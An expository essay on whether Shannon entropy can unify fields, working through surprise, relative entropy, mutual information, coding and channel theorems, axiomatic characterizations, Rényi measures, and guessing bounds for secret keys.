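# Can a single information measure unify a field? Shannon entropy and the measures modelled on it

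## What entropy measures and what a unifying claim asserts

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain the outcome of a random choice is. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, introduced it in 1948 in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, as part of a theory of telegraphs, telephones and television. He wanted to know how much capacity a line needs to carry the messages from a given source, and entropy turned out to be the answer. *Variability as a better characterization of Shannon entropy* (2019) notes that the same expression is now established in computer science, physics, ecology and economics. Because it is used so widely, one might hope that a single number could do for other fields what entropy did for communication.

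Shannon put the meaning of messages aside. An engineer has to design a communication line before anyone knows which message it will carry, so the design depends on the set of possible messages and how probable each one is. Entropy is therefore a property of a probability distribution, not of a single message. A single outcome does have a surprise, which is the easiest place to start explaining entropy.

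### Surprise and entropy

*Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting* (2014) starts from a few requirements for measuring how surprising an outcome is. Surprise should depend only on the outcome's probability p, a certain outcome should have none, and the surprises of independent outcomes should add up. Three heads in a row from a fair coin should therefore be three times as surprising as one. The reciprocal 1/p fails this last requirement because reciprocals of probabilities multiply, so one head would score 2 and three heads would score 8. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the surprise of an outcome is log(1/p), or -log p. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and one head carries 1 bit of surprise while three heads carry 3. Another base would change only the unit.

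Entropy is the average surprise. Multiply the surprise of each outcome by its probability, add up the results, and the sum is

H = -Σ p log p.

Much of what follows uses a small example from Shannon. A source produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and each letter is independent of the ones before. The surprises are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. The entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3, or 1.75 bits per letter.

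The simplest way to send these letters as binary digits is to give every letter two digits. Shannon's code gives A the codeword 0, B 10, C 110 and D 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can split the stream without separators. For example, 0100110 can only be A, B, A, C. Half of the letters use one digit, a quarter use two and the remaining quarter use three, which makes 1.75 digits a letter on average. A thousand letters take about 1,750 digits, compared with 2,000 in the two-digit code.

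The two figures of 1.75 agree because the length of each codeword in binary digits equals the surprise of its letter in bits. This is possible only when every probability is a power of one half. For other sources, a code's average length can only come close to the entropy. Shannon's source coding theorem shows how close it can come, and that no code can average fewer digits per letter than the entropy.

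H is zero when one outcome is certain and greatest when all outcomes are equally likely. For four letters the maximum is log 4, or 2 bits, and at that point no code is better than the lazy one. H also stays the same when a choice is split into stages. In the example, the first question is whether the letter is A, which is an even bet and so worth 1 bit. Half the time the answer is no, and the second question is whether the letter is B, again an even bet. A quarter of the time there is still a choice between C and D, which is also an even bet. Weighting each bit by how often its question is asked gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/4, which is again 1.75 bits. This is an instance of the chain rule, under which the entropy of a pair equals the entropy of the first part plus the average entropy of the second once the first is known.

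### Relative entropy and mutual information

Entropy assumes that whoever is being surprised knows the right probabilities. Relative entropy is the price of having the wrong ones. If outcomes follow a distribution q and somebody expects p, the average extra surprise is

D(q||p) = Σ q log(q/p).

An observer who expects the source's four letters equally often is surprised by 2 bits at every letter. The source's entropy is 1.75 bits, so the relative entropy is 0.25 bit. A code that uses 2 bits for every letter wastes the same amount per letter. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (Landsman, 2026) gives the general rule that, for an observer with uniform expectations, relative entropy is the logarithm of the number of outcomes, minus the entropy.

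The order of q and p matters. An observer who has ruled out D is infinitely surprised by the first D, while one who allows for D and never meets it has only a finite amount of extra surprise on average. Statisticians usually call this extra surprise Kullback-Leibler divergence. (Shannon's paper also contains the term "relative entropy", but there it means entropy divided by its greatest possible value, a ratio of 7/8 for the four letters.) The observer's total average surprise, the 2 bits, is called cross-entropy, and developers minimize it when they pre-train a language model.

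Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the average reduction in the entropy of X from learning Y. Shannon introduces it with a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second, zeros and ones equally often, and corrupts one digit in a hundred. Subtracting the errors to get 990 bits a second overstates the information transmitted, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. Shannon illustrates this with a line so noisy that the digits received are unrelated to those sent. Half of them are still right by chance, so subtracting the errors would give a rate of 500 bits a second, even though the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin.

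The correct amount to subtract is the uncertainty that remains after a digit arrives. If a 0 is received, the digit sent was a 0 with probability 0.99 and a 1 with probability 0.01, which gives an entropy of 0.081 bit. Each digit had an entropy of 1 bit before it was sent, so the mutual information is 1 - 0.081 = 0.919 bit per digit, or 919 bits a second at 1,000 digits a second. For the useless line, the remaining uncertainty is the full 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero.

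### Four claims in one phrase

In *Reinventing Entropy*, a post for the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, Grant sets out to explain the phrase "compression is intelligence", which he calls provocative. The phrase is also ambiguous, like most claims of the form "entropy unifies X". Such a claim can mean any of four things, some much stronger than others.

The weakest unifying claim is that **the same formula appears** in different fields. Suppose that four species make up 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the trees in a wood. An ecologist can put those shares into H and correctly get 1.75 bits. But the ecologist is not sending messages, and the coding theorem does not yet imply anything about the wood. Two fields have a formal analogy when they share an equation but every result has to be established again in the second field.

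Formal analogies can guide research, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes two that did. Descartes' correlation of geometry with algebra led to the unification of the two. Physicists who treated the lines in atomic spectra like the overtones of a vibrating body looked for harmonic patterns among them, until quantum theory explained the lines in an entirely different way. Both programmes started from a resemblance and only one led to unification, so a resemblance is a reason to look further but a poor reason to announce a result. A shared name does not strengthen the case. Landsman repeats a story, which goes back to Shannon himself, that John von Neumann recommended the word "entropy" partly because hardly anyone knows what entropy is, so whoever uses the word wins every argument.

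A stronger claim is that **the same axioms hold**. Shannon listed three requirements for a measure of uncertainty. It should vary continuously with the probabilities, grow with the number of outcomes when they are equally likely, and obey the chain rule. He proved that only -Σ p log p meets all three, up to the choice of unit. The proof does not depend on what the probabilities describe, so anyone who accepts the requirements for a shopper's choice among brands of soap must also accept the formula for that choice.

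Almost everything here depends on the chain rule, which a field may not need. Landsman recounts that in 1961 Alfréd Rényi kept only the weaker requirement that the entropies of independent choices add up. A family of measures, the Rényi entropies, meets this requirement, and Shannon's entropy is the member of order 1. The member of order 2 gives the four-letter source 1.54 bits. Shannon called the proof from his axioms unnecessary for his theory and wrote that the real justification of his definitions "will reside in their implications"; Landsman agrees. In teaching the subject, Scarlett (2025) also separates the axioms from the implications. *CS5275 Lecture 8* offers axioms as motivation and uses compression and communication as problems in which the measures arise as limits on performance.

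A claim that **the same theorem applies** requires such limits. A quantity has an operational meaning when a theorem shows that it is the answer to a question that can be stated without it, such as how short a file can be made. Sometimes one quantity is the answer to questions in two fields. Cover and Thomas (2006), in *Elements of Information Theory*, note that mutual information is both the rate of communication over a noisy line and the amount by which a tip raises the rate at which a gambler's wealth doubles.

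Suppose a gambler bets at even odds on a fair coin and receives tips over Shannon's line, which gets one in a hundred wrong. Without the tips, the gambler cannot make money in the long run. With them, the best policy is to stake 99 per cent of one's wealth on the side the tip favours and 1 per cent on the other, and wealth then grows by an average of 0.919 doublings a bet. This growth rate equals the line's capacity of 0.919 bits per digit, and the calculation does not assume any likeness between betting and telegraphy.

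Landsman makes a similar distinction when comparing the entropies of classical and quantum physics. He finds the connection between their formulas superficial. The deeper link is that each gives the rate at which the chance of error falls when a statistician uses repeated observations to decide between two hypotheses. The relative entropy between the uneven four-letter source and a source with equal frequencies is 0.25 bit, so once the sample is long, every four additional letters roughly halve the chance of mistaking the equal-frequency source for the uneven one.

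The final claim is that **the numbers convert into one another**. A law turns a measure's value in one domain into a quantity that people measure independently in another. Entropy in physics is an example. In 1865, Rudolf Clausius defined the change in thermodynamic entropy during a reversible process as the heat absorbed divided by the temperature. In statistical physics, entropy is S = k log W, where W is the number of microscopic arrangements open to a body. Boltzmann's constant, k, converts the logarithm into joules per kelvin, so counting arrangements predicts what a calorimeter and a thermometer will show.

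Algebra cannot establish whether a conversion factor between two quantities exists or what its value is; that has to be determined empirically. Boltzmann's constant k does not by itself settle how the entropy of a message relates to that of a gas. *Variability as a better characterization of Shannon entropy* excludes thermodynamic entropy because it is defined in terms of heat and work, whereas Shannon entropy is defined in terms of a probability distribution. *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting* finds no perfect correspondence between the two.

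The stronger the claim, the more we can infer from it. A shared formula alone implies nothing about the new field. Shared axioms determine which formula to use, but not what the resulting number is useful for. A shared theorem's conclusions hold wherever its conditions are met, and an exchange rate lets a measurement in one field stand in for a measurement in the other. It is a mistake to establish a weaker claim and then draw inferences that only a stronger one supports.

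### Coverage

A unifying claim can also be too wide, regardless of its strength. A measure's coverage is the range of a field's questions that its value settles. A full-coverage measure would be a single number claimed to settle all of a field's questions about how much of its subject a system has, such as how much intelligence or how much safety.

Claims that Shannon's theory applies widely came early. Warren Weaver's opening essay in *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949) sorts the problems of communication into three levels. The technical problem is how accurately symbols arrive, the semantic problem is how precisely they convey the intended meaning, and the effectiveness problem is whether the received meaning changes conduct in the desired way. Weaver grants that Shannon's mathematics deals in the first instance with only the technical problem, but he holds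 that it is "to a significant degree" also a theory of meaning and effect.

Part of Weaver's case is sound. Symbols that fail to arrive can't convey a meaning, so any limit on accurate transmission also limits the other two levels. But knowing that limit doesn't answer the questions those levels raise. In Weaver's own illustration, a sender chooses freely between two messages, the text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". The entropy of the choice is 1 bit, and a single binary digit is enough to tell the receiver which message was picked. That completely settles the technical question without helping a reader understand the Bible, and the same would be true if the other message were a page of nonsense.

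Strength and coverage therefore vary independently. In Weaver's example, entropy is supported by a theorem but settles only one of the three kinds of problem he lists. An index could also touch on everything researchers in a field care about without any supporting theorem.

For any proposed measure, we should therefore ask which of the four claims holds in its field, and why. Entropy has long been used in communication, in the related problems of guessing, secrecy and control, and in physics, psychology and ecology. Its results there are varied enough to provide tests for newer proposals about intelligence and about the capability, alignment and safety of AI systems. Some of the newer measures are information measures in the strict sense, and others are scores meant to serve the same purpose.

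## Communication: the theorems that made entropy general

In a 1928 paper that Shannon built on in 1948, Ralph Hartley measured information as the logarithm of the number of possible messages. By that measure, a record of 1,000 coin tosses always holds 1,000 bits, because 2^1000 sequences of heads and tails are possible. Shannon brought in the probabilities. If the coin lands heads only one time in ten, nearly all of those sequences are so unlikely that an engineer designing a code can almost ignore them, and the record shrinks to about 469 bits.

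### What leaving out meaning bought

Shannon sets meaning aside and studies the source rather than the individual message. A source is a random process that produces symbols one after another, with probabilities that may depend on earlier symbols. Shannon counts written English, German and Chinese as sources, along with speech and television once their signals are rounded to a fixed set of levels.

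English is a hard case because people don't choose letters at random when they write. Shannon tested how well a random process could imitate it by generating text in a series of approximations. He began with 26 letters and a space, all equally likely, then used the letter frequencies of English, then the frequencies of pairs and triples of letters, and finally those of words and pairs of words. To imitate the letter pairs, he opened a book at random and noted a letter, opened it at another page and read until he found the same letter, and wrote down the letter that followed it. His text from word pairs includes "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which is meaningless but has much of the structure of English.

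A designer needs only the statistical structure of messages to save time on a line. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is roughly 50 per cent redundant, based on regularities extending over about eight letters, so an ideal code could send telegrams in about half the time. One of his methods was to delete letters from a passage and ask a reader to restore them. If the reader succeeds with half the letters missing, the redundancy must exceed 50 per cent. The reader may well use the meaning to fill the gaps, but in the theory the result measures only how predictable the letters are.

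Leaving out meaning put very different messages on a common scale. An engineer can compare the number of reasonably likely television pictures with the number of reasonably likely telegrams, even though no one can say how much more a picture means than a telegram.

The drawback is that entropy depends on the random process an engineer chooses to model the source, so the same output can have two different entropies, both correct. Shannon's example is a machine that computes the digits of π. Its output involves no chance, so its entropy is zero, and no channel is needed because a second machine at the receiving end could compute the same digits. If a second machine is impractical, the engineer can ignore where the digits come from and treat them as random, with an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, per digit.

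### How far a file can shrink

If the coin that lands heads one time in ten is tossed 1,000 times, a particular sequence with k heads has probability 0.1^k × 0.9^(1000-k). The most likely single sequence is therefore all tails, with probability about 2^-152. But all tails is very unlikely to occur, because it is only one sequence, while about 2^464 sequences have exactly 100 heads.

By the law of large numbers, the share of heads in a long run is almost certainly close to one in ten. A sequence of 1,000 tosses with exactly 100 heads has a surprise of 100 × log 10 + 900 × log(10/9), or 469 bits, which is 1,000 times the coin's entropy of 0.469 bits per toss.

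The sequences that turn up thus have probabilities of roughly 2^-469 each, and together they account for nearly all the probability, so there must be about 2^469 of them. Information theorists call these the typical sequences. They are only one in 2^531 of all sequences, but a run of tosses almost always produces one of them.

To encode a sequence, the sender numbers the typical sequences and sends the number, which takes 469 binary digits. One extra digit in front marks whether the sequence is an exception, and exceptions are spelled out in full with 1,000 digits. Exceptions are rare when sequences are long, so they hardly affect the average length. Shannon's first proof of the source coding theorem works this way, except that it marks exceptions with a reserved sequence instead of an extra digit.

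A code with fewer digits has too few labels. Four hundred digits make 2^400 labels, and even if the designer assigns them to the likeliest sequences, those sequences occur in only about 2 per cent of runs. No code can avoid this limit, which is the converse half of the theorem.

For a run as short as 1,000 tosses, 469 digits is only an approximation. The number of heads typically strays from 100 by nine or ten, and each additional head adds 3.17 bits of surprise. Labels of 469 digits cover about 57 per cent of runs, and covering 99 per cent takes about 530 digits. But the number of extra digits needed grows more slowly than the run. For a million tosses, about 471,000 digits cover 99 per cent of runs, or 0.471 per toss, while 460,000 would almost never be enough. Shannon proves that for any share of runs strictly between 0 and 1 that the designer wants to cover, the digits needed per toss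 approach H as the run grows.

His second proof gives every sequence its own codeword and lets the lengths vary. He sorts the sequences from most to least probable, adds up the probabilities of all the sequences ahead of a given one, and writes the total as a binary fraction, keeping just enough places to distinguish it from the totals that follow. The length of each codeword then exceeds the surprise of its sequence by less than one digit. That excess can be large for a single toss, but coding tosses in blocks spreads it over the whole block. With blocks of 100 tosses, the average length per toss is within 0.01 digit of the entropy.

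Even very short blocks help. Coding the biased coin one toss at a time takes a full digit per toss and saves nothing. The four possible pairs of tosses have probabilities 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. Giving them codewords of one, two, three and three digits respectively reduces the average to 1.29 digits per pair, or 0.645 per toss. The best code for triples averages 0.533 digits per toss.

### Sending through noise

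Shannon showed that errors on a noisy line can be made as rare as desired without the speed falling toward zero. He acknowledged that one would expect otherwise, and repetition shows why. The line described earlier carries 1,000 binary digits a second and flips one in a hundred. If the sender sends every digit three times and the receiver goes by the majority, errors fall from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000, but only 333 message digits a second get through. If every digit is sent five times, errors fall to about 1 in 100,000 and the speed to 200 digits a second. With this method, errors approach zero only as the speed does too.

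A line's capacity is the largest mutual information between what goes in and what comes out,

C = max I(X;Y).

The maximum is taken over the probabilities of the sender using each symbol, because the sender can choose them to suit the noise. One of Shannon's examples has three symbols. Noise never alters the first, but it can change the second into the third or the third into the second. Without noise, the sender should use all three equally, and the capacity is log 3, or 1.58 bits. If noise changes the second and third symbols half of the time, the receiver cannot tell them apart, so they serve as a single symbol. The capacity is then 1 bit, and the sender should use the first symbol half of the time.

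For the line that flips one digit in a hundred, using 0 and 1 equally often is best, so its capacity is the 919 bits a second already calculated. By the noisy-channel theorem, a suitable code can send information at any rate below capacity with errors as rare as the designer likes. On this line, errors can be made that rare without reducing the rate below 900 bits a second, provided the blocks are long enough. Above capacity, the receiver's remaining uncertainty is at least the amount by which the rate exceeds capacity.

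The proof is another count of typical sequences. Suppose the sender works in blocks of 1,000 digits. The noise flips about ten digits in a block, and since its entropy is 0.081 bit per digit, there are about 2^81 typical patterns of flips. Any received block could therefore have come from about 2^81 different blocks. If the sender uses all 2^1000 possible blocks, the receiver cannot tell which of these was sent.

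Suppose the sender and receiver agree on a random list of 2^900 blocks, and the sender uses only those. One block in 2^100 is on the list. Among the 2^81 candidates for a received block, the expected number of wrong ones on the list is 2^81 divided by 2^100, or 2^-19, which is about one in 500,000. The receiver can therefore nearly always identify the sent block as the only candidate on the list. With a list of 2^930 blocks, the same calculation gives 2^11, or more than 2,000 wrong candidates. The dividing line is a list of 2^919 blocks, where the expected number of wrong candidates is one.

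Shannon proved that a good code exists without constructing one. He averaged the error rate over all the ways of choosing a code, and argued that if the average is small, at least one code must have an error rate that small. He admitted that using the proof to build a code would generally be impractical, and that nobody had explicitly described codes that approach the ideal, apart from trivial cases and certain limiting ones.

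Shannon did have one example, found by a method of Richard Hamming's, of a code that corrects every error and runs exactly at capacity. The noise works on blocks of seven digits and either leaves a block alone or flips exactly one digit, with all eight cases equally likely. It takes 3 bits to identify the case, which leaves 4 bits of capacity in every seven digits. Hamming's code puts four message digits in each block. The other three are check digits, each chosen to make the number of ones even within its own group of four positions. The receiver checks the three groups and writes 0 for an even count and 1 for an odd one. The three results form a binary number that gives the position of the wrong digit, or zero if there is none.

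### One unit for sources and lines

Together, the theorems let engineers design one device to compress the source into binary digits and another to protect those digits against noise. The compressor can be designed from the statistics of the source alone, without considering the line, while the protective code requires only the statistics of the noise. Engineers call this the separation of source coding from channel coding.

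In the limit of long blocks, a code made for a particular source and a particular line can do no better than separate codes for each. Shannon proves that separate coding can transmit reliably whenever the source produces information more slowly than the line's capacity, and that no method can when the source produces it faster.

The maximum number of symbols a line can carry per second is therefore its capacity divided by the entropy of the source. Here are the maximum rates for the biased coin and Shannon's four-letter source on three lines. The teletype has 32 symbols of equal duration, each carrying 5 bits, and is assumed to send ten per second.

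| Source | Noiseless line, 1,000 bits a second | Noisy line, 919 bits a second | Teletype, 50 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased coin, 0.469 bit a toss | 2,132 tosses | 1,960 tosses | 107 tosses |
| Four-letter source, 1.75 bits a letter | 571 letters | 525 letters | 29 letters |

Every entry is calculated from one number for the source and one for the line, so twenty numbers would be enough to cover all hundred combinations of ten sources and ten lines. Entropy is general within communication in the sense that it can be used to calculate how fast a line can carry a source, even when the two are as different as a teletype and a run of coin tosses. The theorems guarantee that this rate is the best available.

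Engineers do not always code the source and the channel separately. Shannon points out that telegraph operators sent English without compressing it, although compression could have saved about half the time on a noiseless line. The redundancy helped because a reader could restore garbled letters from the context. He thought this approach was probably not a bad approximation to ideal coding in many cases.

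### Where the limits depend on conditions

One condition is that the designer knows the source's statistics, since a code built on the wrong probabilities wastes digits. This is not always a serious restriction, because a compression program can estimate the statistics as it reads the file, and the extra digits per symbol shrink toward zero as the file grows.

The source should also be stationary and ergodic. Stationary means that its probabilities do not change over time. Ergodic means that every long sequence it produces has the same statistics, apart from a set of sequences with probability zero. A coin with a fixed bias meets both conditions, but one whose bias slowly changes as it wears down is not stationary.

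A source can be stationary without being ergodic. Suppose somebody picks a coin once, a fair coin with probability 0.2 or the biased coin with probability 0.8, and then tosses it forever. The source's entropy per toss is the weighted average of 1 and 0.469 bits, or 0.575 bits. Over many picks, a code that adapts to the coin will average 575 digits per 1,000 tosses, but no single long run will be close to that average. Every 1,000 tosses need about 469 digits if the coin is biased and 1,000 if it is fair, so a file of 575 digits is too large 80% of the time and too small the rest.

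Shannon treats such mixed sources in an appendix and finds that a step function takes the place of the single limit. For the two coins the function is 0.469 as long as the designer wants to cover less than 80 per cent of runs, and 1 beyond that. (The appendix describes the function as decreasing, which must be a slip, because covering more runs cannot take fewer sequences.)

In the 1990s Te Sun Han and Sergio Verdú developed a general theory for sources and lines that are neither stationary nor ergodic. They use the whole distribution of surprise per symbol, which they call the information spectrum, instead of a single number. The upper edge of the spectrum determines how many bits per symbol a fixed-length file needs if it must almost never overflow. For the two coins, this is 1 bit. The capacity of a noisy line similarly depends on the lower edge of the spectrum of information transmitted.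 Entropy is enough when the spectrum narrows to a single point, as it does for an ergodic source.

The need for long blocks is a different kind of condition. Long blocks cause delay, because the transmitter has to collect a whole block before encoding it and the receiver has to wait for all of it. With short blocks, chance variation in the noise matters. In the random-list example, the estimate of one wrong candidate in 500,000 assumed ten flipped digits. If the noise flips fourteen, which is not unusual, there are about 2^103 possible patterns and about eight wrong candidates on the list.

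Yury Polyanskiy, Vincent Poor and Verdú worked out the correction in 2010. The best rate for a block of n digits falls short of capacity by an amount that shrinks as 1/√n. This shortfall also depends on how much the information transmitted varies from digit to digit and on the failure rate the designer will accept. For blocks of 1,000 digits on the noisy line, with one failure in a thousand blocks, their approximation gives about 860 bits a block, compared with 919 at capacity. Two lines with equal capacities can have different best rates at this length, so capacity alone is not enough to rank them.

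The designer must also accept some risk of error, however small. On a line that can flip any digit, any block can turn into any other, so the line cannot carry any information without some risk of error, whatever its capacity.

Finally, separation can fail when several senders share a line. Thomas Cover, Abbas El Gamal and Masoud Salehi gave an example in 1980. Two senders each put in a binary digit, and the receiver gets only the sum, 0, 1 or 2. The senders' data are related, so that the pairs (0,0), (0,1) and (1,1) each occur a third of the time and (1,0) never does. If both send their digits uncoded, the sum identifies the pair without error. With separation, the data compress to log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits a pair, but two independent codes can get at most 1.5 bits through each use of the line. Compression removes the relation between the two streams that made the sum readable. In a network,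 then, the bit rates of the sources and the line are not enough to determine what can get through.

### Whether the axioms explain the generality

Another explanation of entropy's reach does not depend on coding. If every reasonable measure of uncertainty has to be -Σ p log p, many fields will naturally arrive at the same formula. Shannon seems to have proved this from three axioms, which require the measure to be continuous in the probabilities, to grow with the number of equally likely outcomes, and to obey the chain rule.

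The short proof starts with equally likely options. A choice among eight is equivalent to three successive choices between two, so by the chain rule it must have three times the entropy of one such choice. Likewise, a choice among n^k options must have k times the entropy of a choice among n. If entropy also increases with the number of options, only a multiple of the logarithm meets these conditions. The argument for unequal probabilities builds on this result. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and are assigned three, two and one of six equally likely lottery tickets. Drawing a ticket has entropy log 6. Drawing the outcome first and then one of its tickets has entropy H + 1/2 × log 3 + 1/3 × log 2, where H is the entropy of the outcome. The chain rule makes the two entropies equal, so H is 1.46 bits, which matches the formula. Continuity extends the result to irrational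 probabilities.

Shannon thought his theory did not need this result and included it chiefly to make some later definitions plausible. His proofs of the coding theorems support this view, since they count sequences and use the law of large numbers without relying on the formula being the only one that meets the axioms.

Nor are the axioms equally innocent. Continuity and growth rule out very little. Lad, Sanfilippo and Agrò (2015), in *Extropy*, define a measure that satisfies both,

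J = -Σ (1-p) log(1-p).

Extropy equals entropy when there are two outcomes and is greatest when all outcomes are equally likely. It breaks the chain rule, since one fair coin has an extropy of 1 bit but two fair coins together have only 1.25 bits. Extropy stays below 1.45 bits however many outcomes there are, so it cannot give the length of a file. Lad and colleagues want to use it to score forecasts, where file length is irrelevant. They also recall that the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who did much to spread the use of entropy, found the chain rule less compelling than the other axioms and invited his readers to find a better argument for it.

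One could object that extropy fails too badly to be a serious rival, since it does not even add up over independent coins. But additivity, which the Rényi entropies share, is not enough to single out entropy either. The member of order α, for any positive α other than 1, is

H_α = (1/(1-α)) log Σ p^α.

As α approaches 1, Rényi entropy approaches Shannon entropy, and as α grows without limit, it approaches min-entropy, which depends only on the most likely outcome. For two independent choices, the sum Σ p^α for the pair is the product of the separate sums, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so every member of the family is additive. Every member is also continuous and grows with the number of equally likely outcomes. Weighted averages of the members share all three properties, so requiring additivity still leaves infinitely many candidates.

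The chain rule is a stricter requirement, because it also covers choices that depend on each other. Rényi entropy of order 2 does not satisfy it. For the four-letter source, this entropy is 1.54 bits. The letter is A half of the time, so the choice between A and the other letters has an entropy of 1 bit. When the letter is not A, the choice among B, C and D has an order-2 entropy of 1.42 bits. The chain rule would therefore give a total of 1 + ½ × 1.42 = 1.71 bits instead of 1.54.

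Converting each branch's value from bits to a probability before averaging repairs the rule at order 2. The branch with nothing left to decide has 0 bits, or probability 1, and the other has 1.42 bits, or probability 0.375. These probabilities average 0.6875, which converts back to 0.54 bits, and adding the 1 bit for the first question gives 1.54. *Generalized Shannon-Khinchin Axioms and Uniqueness Theorem for Pseudo-additive Entropies* (Ilić and Stanković, 2013) extends a result of Jizba and Arimitsu to prove that this works in general. It keeps the other axioms but lets the chain rule average in a different way, with weights proportional to p^α. Once the unit is fixed, the only measures left are the Rényi entropies, with Shannon's as the case of order 1. A particular way of averaging over the branches of a choice therefore singles out Shannon entropy.

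Other lists of axioms single out other quantities, and sometimes a single axiom makes the difference. *An axiomatic characterization of mutual information* (Fullwood, 2021) gives six axioms that only mutual information satisfies, up to the choice of unit. The joint entropy of a pair satisfies all but the requirement that the measure be zero when one variable is constant. The average entropy of one variable given the other fails only the requirement of symmetry. A uniqueness theorem is a good guide to what distinguishes one measure from similar ones, but researchers still have to decide which list of axioms suits their problem.

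### The same result for comparing distributions

The question of how far apart two distributions are has a similar answer. Two requirements are hard to refuse. Processing the data should never make the distributions easier to tell apart, since it can only discard information, and the scores of independent experiments should add. Xiaosheng Mu, Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz found every measure that meets both, on the condition that the ratio of the two probabilities stays within fixed bounds. Balsubramani (2026), in *All you need is log*, sets out their result. The measures are the Rényi divergences,

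R_t(q||p) = (1/(t-1)) log Σ q^t p^(1-t),

together with their limits and all positive combinations of them, in either direction. Relative entropy is the limit at order 1.

Different orders can give very different values. For the four-letter source q and a source p that uses the letters equally often, the divergence is 0.13 bit at order 1/2, 0.25 bit at order 1, 0.46 bit at order 2 and 1 bit at infinite order. All four measures meet both requirements.

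The requirements do fix the logarithm. Repeating an experiment n times multiplies an additive score by n but raises the sum Σ q^t p^(1-t) to the nth power. Balsubramani proves that any acceptable score that depends on the distributions only through such a sum, with the order t between 0 and 1, must be a multiple of the sum's logarithm. This explains why logarithms keep turning up in unrelated fields that repeat experiments, but not why the same order should turn up in them.

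Deriving relative entropy takes a further requirement, again about averaging. Balsubramani cites a theorem on the cost of experiments, which assumes that an experiment run with probability one half, and otherwise revealing nothing, costs half as much as the full experiment. Given this assumption, additivity and some technical conditions, the only possible cost measures are combinations of relative entropies.

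With three or more distributions, the choice widens further. Balsubramani extends the result to any fixed number of them, and credits an earlier paper with first proving it for finite sets of outcomes. The typical building block is minus the logarithm of a sum over the outcomes. Each term in the sum is the product of the probabilities that the distributions give to that outcome, each raised to the power of its distribution's weight, and the weights add up to 1. When the weights are positive fractions, the block is the rate at which the chance that independent samples from the distributions show identical frequencies falls toward zero as the samples grow, with their sizes in proportion to the weights.

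Balsubramani considers three distributions over three outcomes. Each gives probability 0.9 to a different outcome and 0.05 to each of the other two. With equal weights, the block is 0.934 nats. In the long run, each additional round of draws, one from each distribution, makes a perfect match between the samples about 16 times less likely.

A complete list also needs blocks with one weight above 1 and the others zero or negative, limiting cases that depend only on the largest value of a ratio, and the relative entropies between pairs. Balsubramani shows that none of these kinds can be left out. The condition of bounded ratios cannot simply be dropped, because without it some measures meet both requirements but are not on the list.

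In communication, the chain rule and its use of averages follow from the cost of storing or sending digits, so the rule need not be assumed as a principle about uncertainty. A file describing two related items can consist of a file for the first followed by a file for the second, given the first. The lengths add, and a designer who pays for storage or line time pays for the average length. In a field where the quantity that matters depends on something else, such as the most likely outcome alone, this reason for averaging is missing, and so is the argument for preferring Shannon entropy to the other Rényi entropies.

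## Guessing, secrecy and control: problems that entropy does not settle

In the study of secrecy, the most likely outcome can matter more than the average. Suppose a manufacturer sells devices that each open with a secret key. Half of the owners keep the factory default, which is publicly known. Each of the remaining owners has a key that a random number generator picked from 2^128 other values, all equally likely. An attacker knows all this, but not whether a particular device still uses the default key.

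### One key and three measures

The default key has probability 1/2 and a surprise of 1 bit. Every other key has probability 2^-129 and a surprise of 129 bits. The average of 1 and 129 is 65, so the key has a Shannon entropy of 65 bits. Its min-entropy, which depends only on the most likely value, is 1 bit.

The attacker's best plan is to try the default first and then the other values in any order. Half of the time this takes one guess. Otherwise it takes about 2^127 guesses on average, half of the 2^128 values. The overall average, called the guesswork, is therefore about 2^126.

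The 65 bits measure the average storage needed per key. If the manufacturer keeps a register of a million keys, it can write one binary digit for each default key and 129 for each of the others. The register then takes about 65 million digits, and no other code would average fewer.

An engineer who took the 65 bits as a measure of the key's strength would expect it to resist attack as well as one chosen uniformly from 2^65 values. The two keys compare as follows.

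| Question | Key with a default | Uniform 65-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Digits per key in a long register | 65 | 65 |
| Chance that the first guess is right | 1/2 | 2^-65 |
| Average number of guesses | about 2^126 | about 2^64 |
| Fair random bits obtainable from one key | 1 | 65 |

The engineer would be wrong in both directions. An attacker who tries the default on a thousand devices gets into about 500 of them. The average number of guesses needed is about 2^126, which makes the key look far stronger than the uniform one, but nobody can make that many guesses. A sensible attacker tries the default once on each device and moves on if it fails.

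*Guesswork Subject to a Total Entropy Budget* (Rezaee, Beirami and colleagues, 2017) shows the same pattern more generally. If the total entropy of a secret is fixed, making its symbols less uniform increases both the average number of guesses needed and the chance that an attacker with a limited number of guesses will succeed.

### What entropy implies about guessing

Entropy does give a lower bound on the average number of guesses. Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, proved that a secret whose entropy H is at least 2 bits takes at least 2^H/4 + 1 guesses on average. For the key with a default, this bound is about 2^63, far below the true average of 2^126.

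Massey also showed that entropy gives no useful upper bound on the average number of guesses. His counterexample has one dominant value and many rare ones. Suppose a billion rare values equally share a total probability of two in a million, and the dominant value has the rest. The entropy is then about one ten-thousandth of a bit, but the average number of guesses is about 1,000, because the rare values take about half a billion guesses on average. With more rare values and a smaller total probability for them, the entropy can approach zero while the average stays at about 1,000.

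The Rényi entropy of order 1/2 does better. Every value y that the attacker tries before the value x is at least as probable as x, so the ratio √(p(y)/p(x)) is at least 1. The place of x in the queue is therefore no greater than the sum of these ratios over all y. Averaging over x gives

average number of guesses ≤ (Σ √p)²,

and the right-hand side is 2 raised to the entropy of order 1/2. Arikan (1996), in *An inequality on guessing and its application to sequential decoding*, proved the converse. With M possible values, no order of guessing can bring the average below the same quantity divided by 1 + ln M. For the key with a default, the entropy of order 1/2 is 127 bits and the divisor is about 90, so the average has to lie between 2^120 and 2^127. Arikan's result gives this Rényi entropy an operational meaning.

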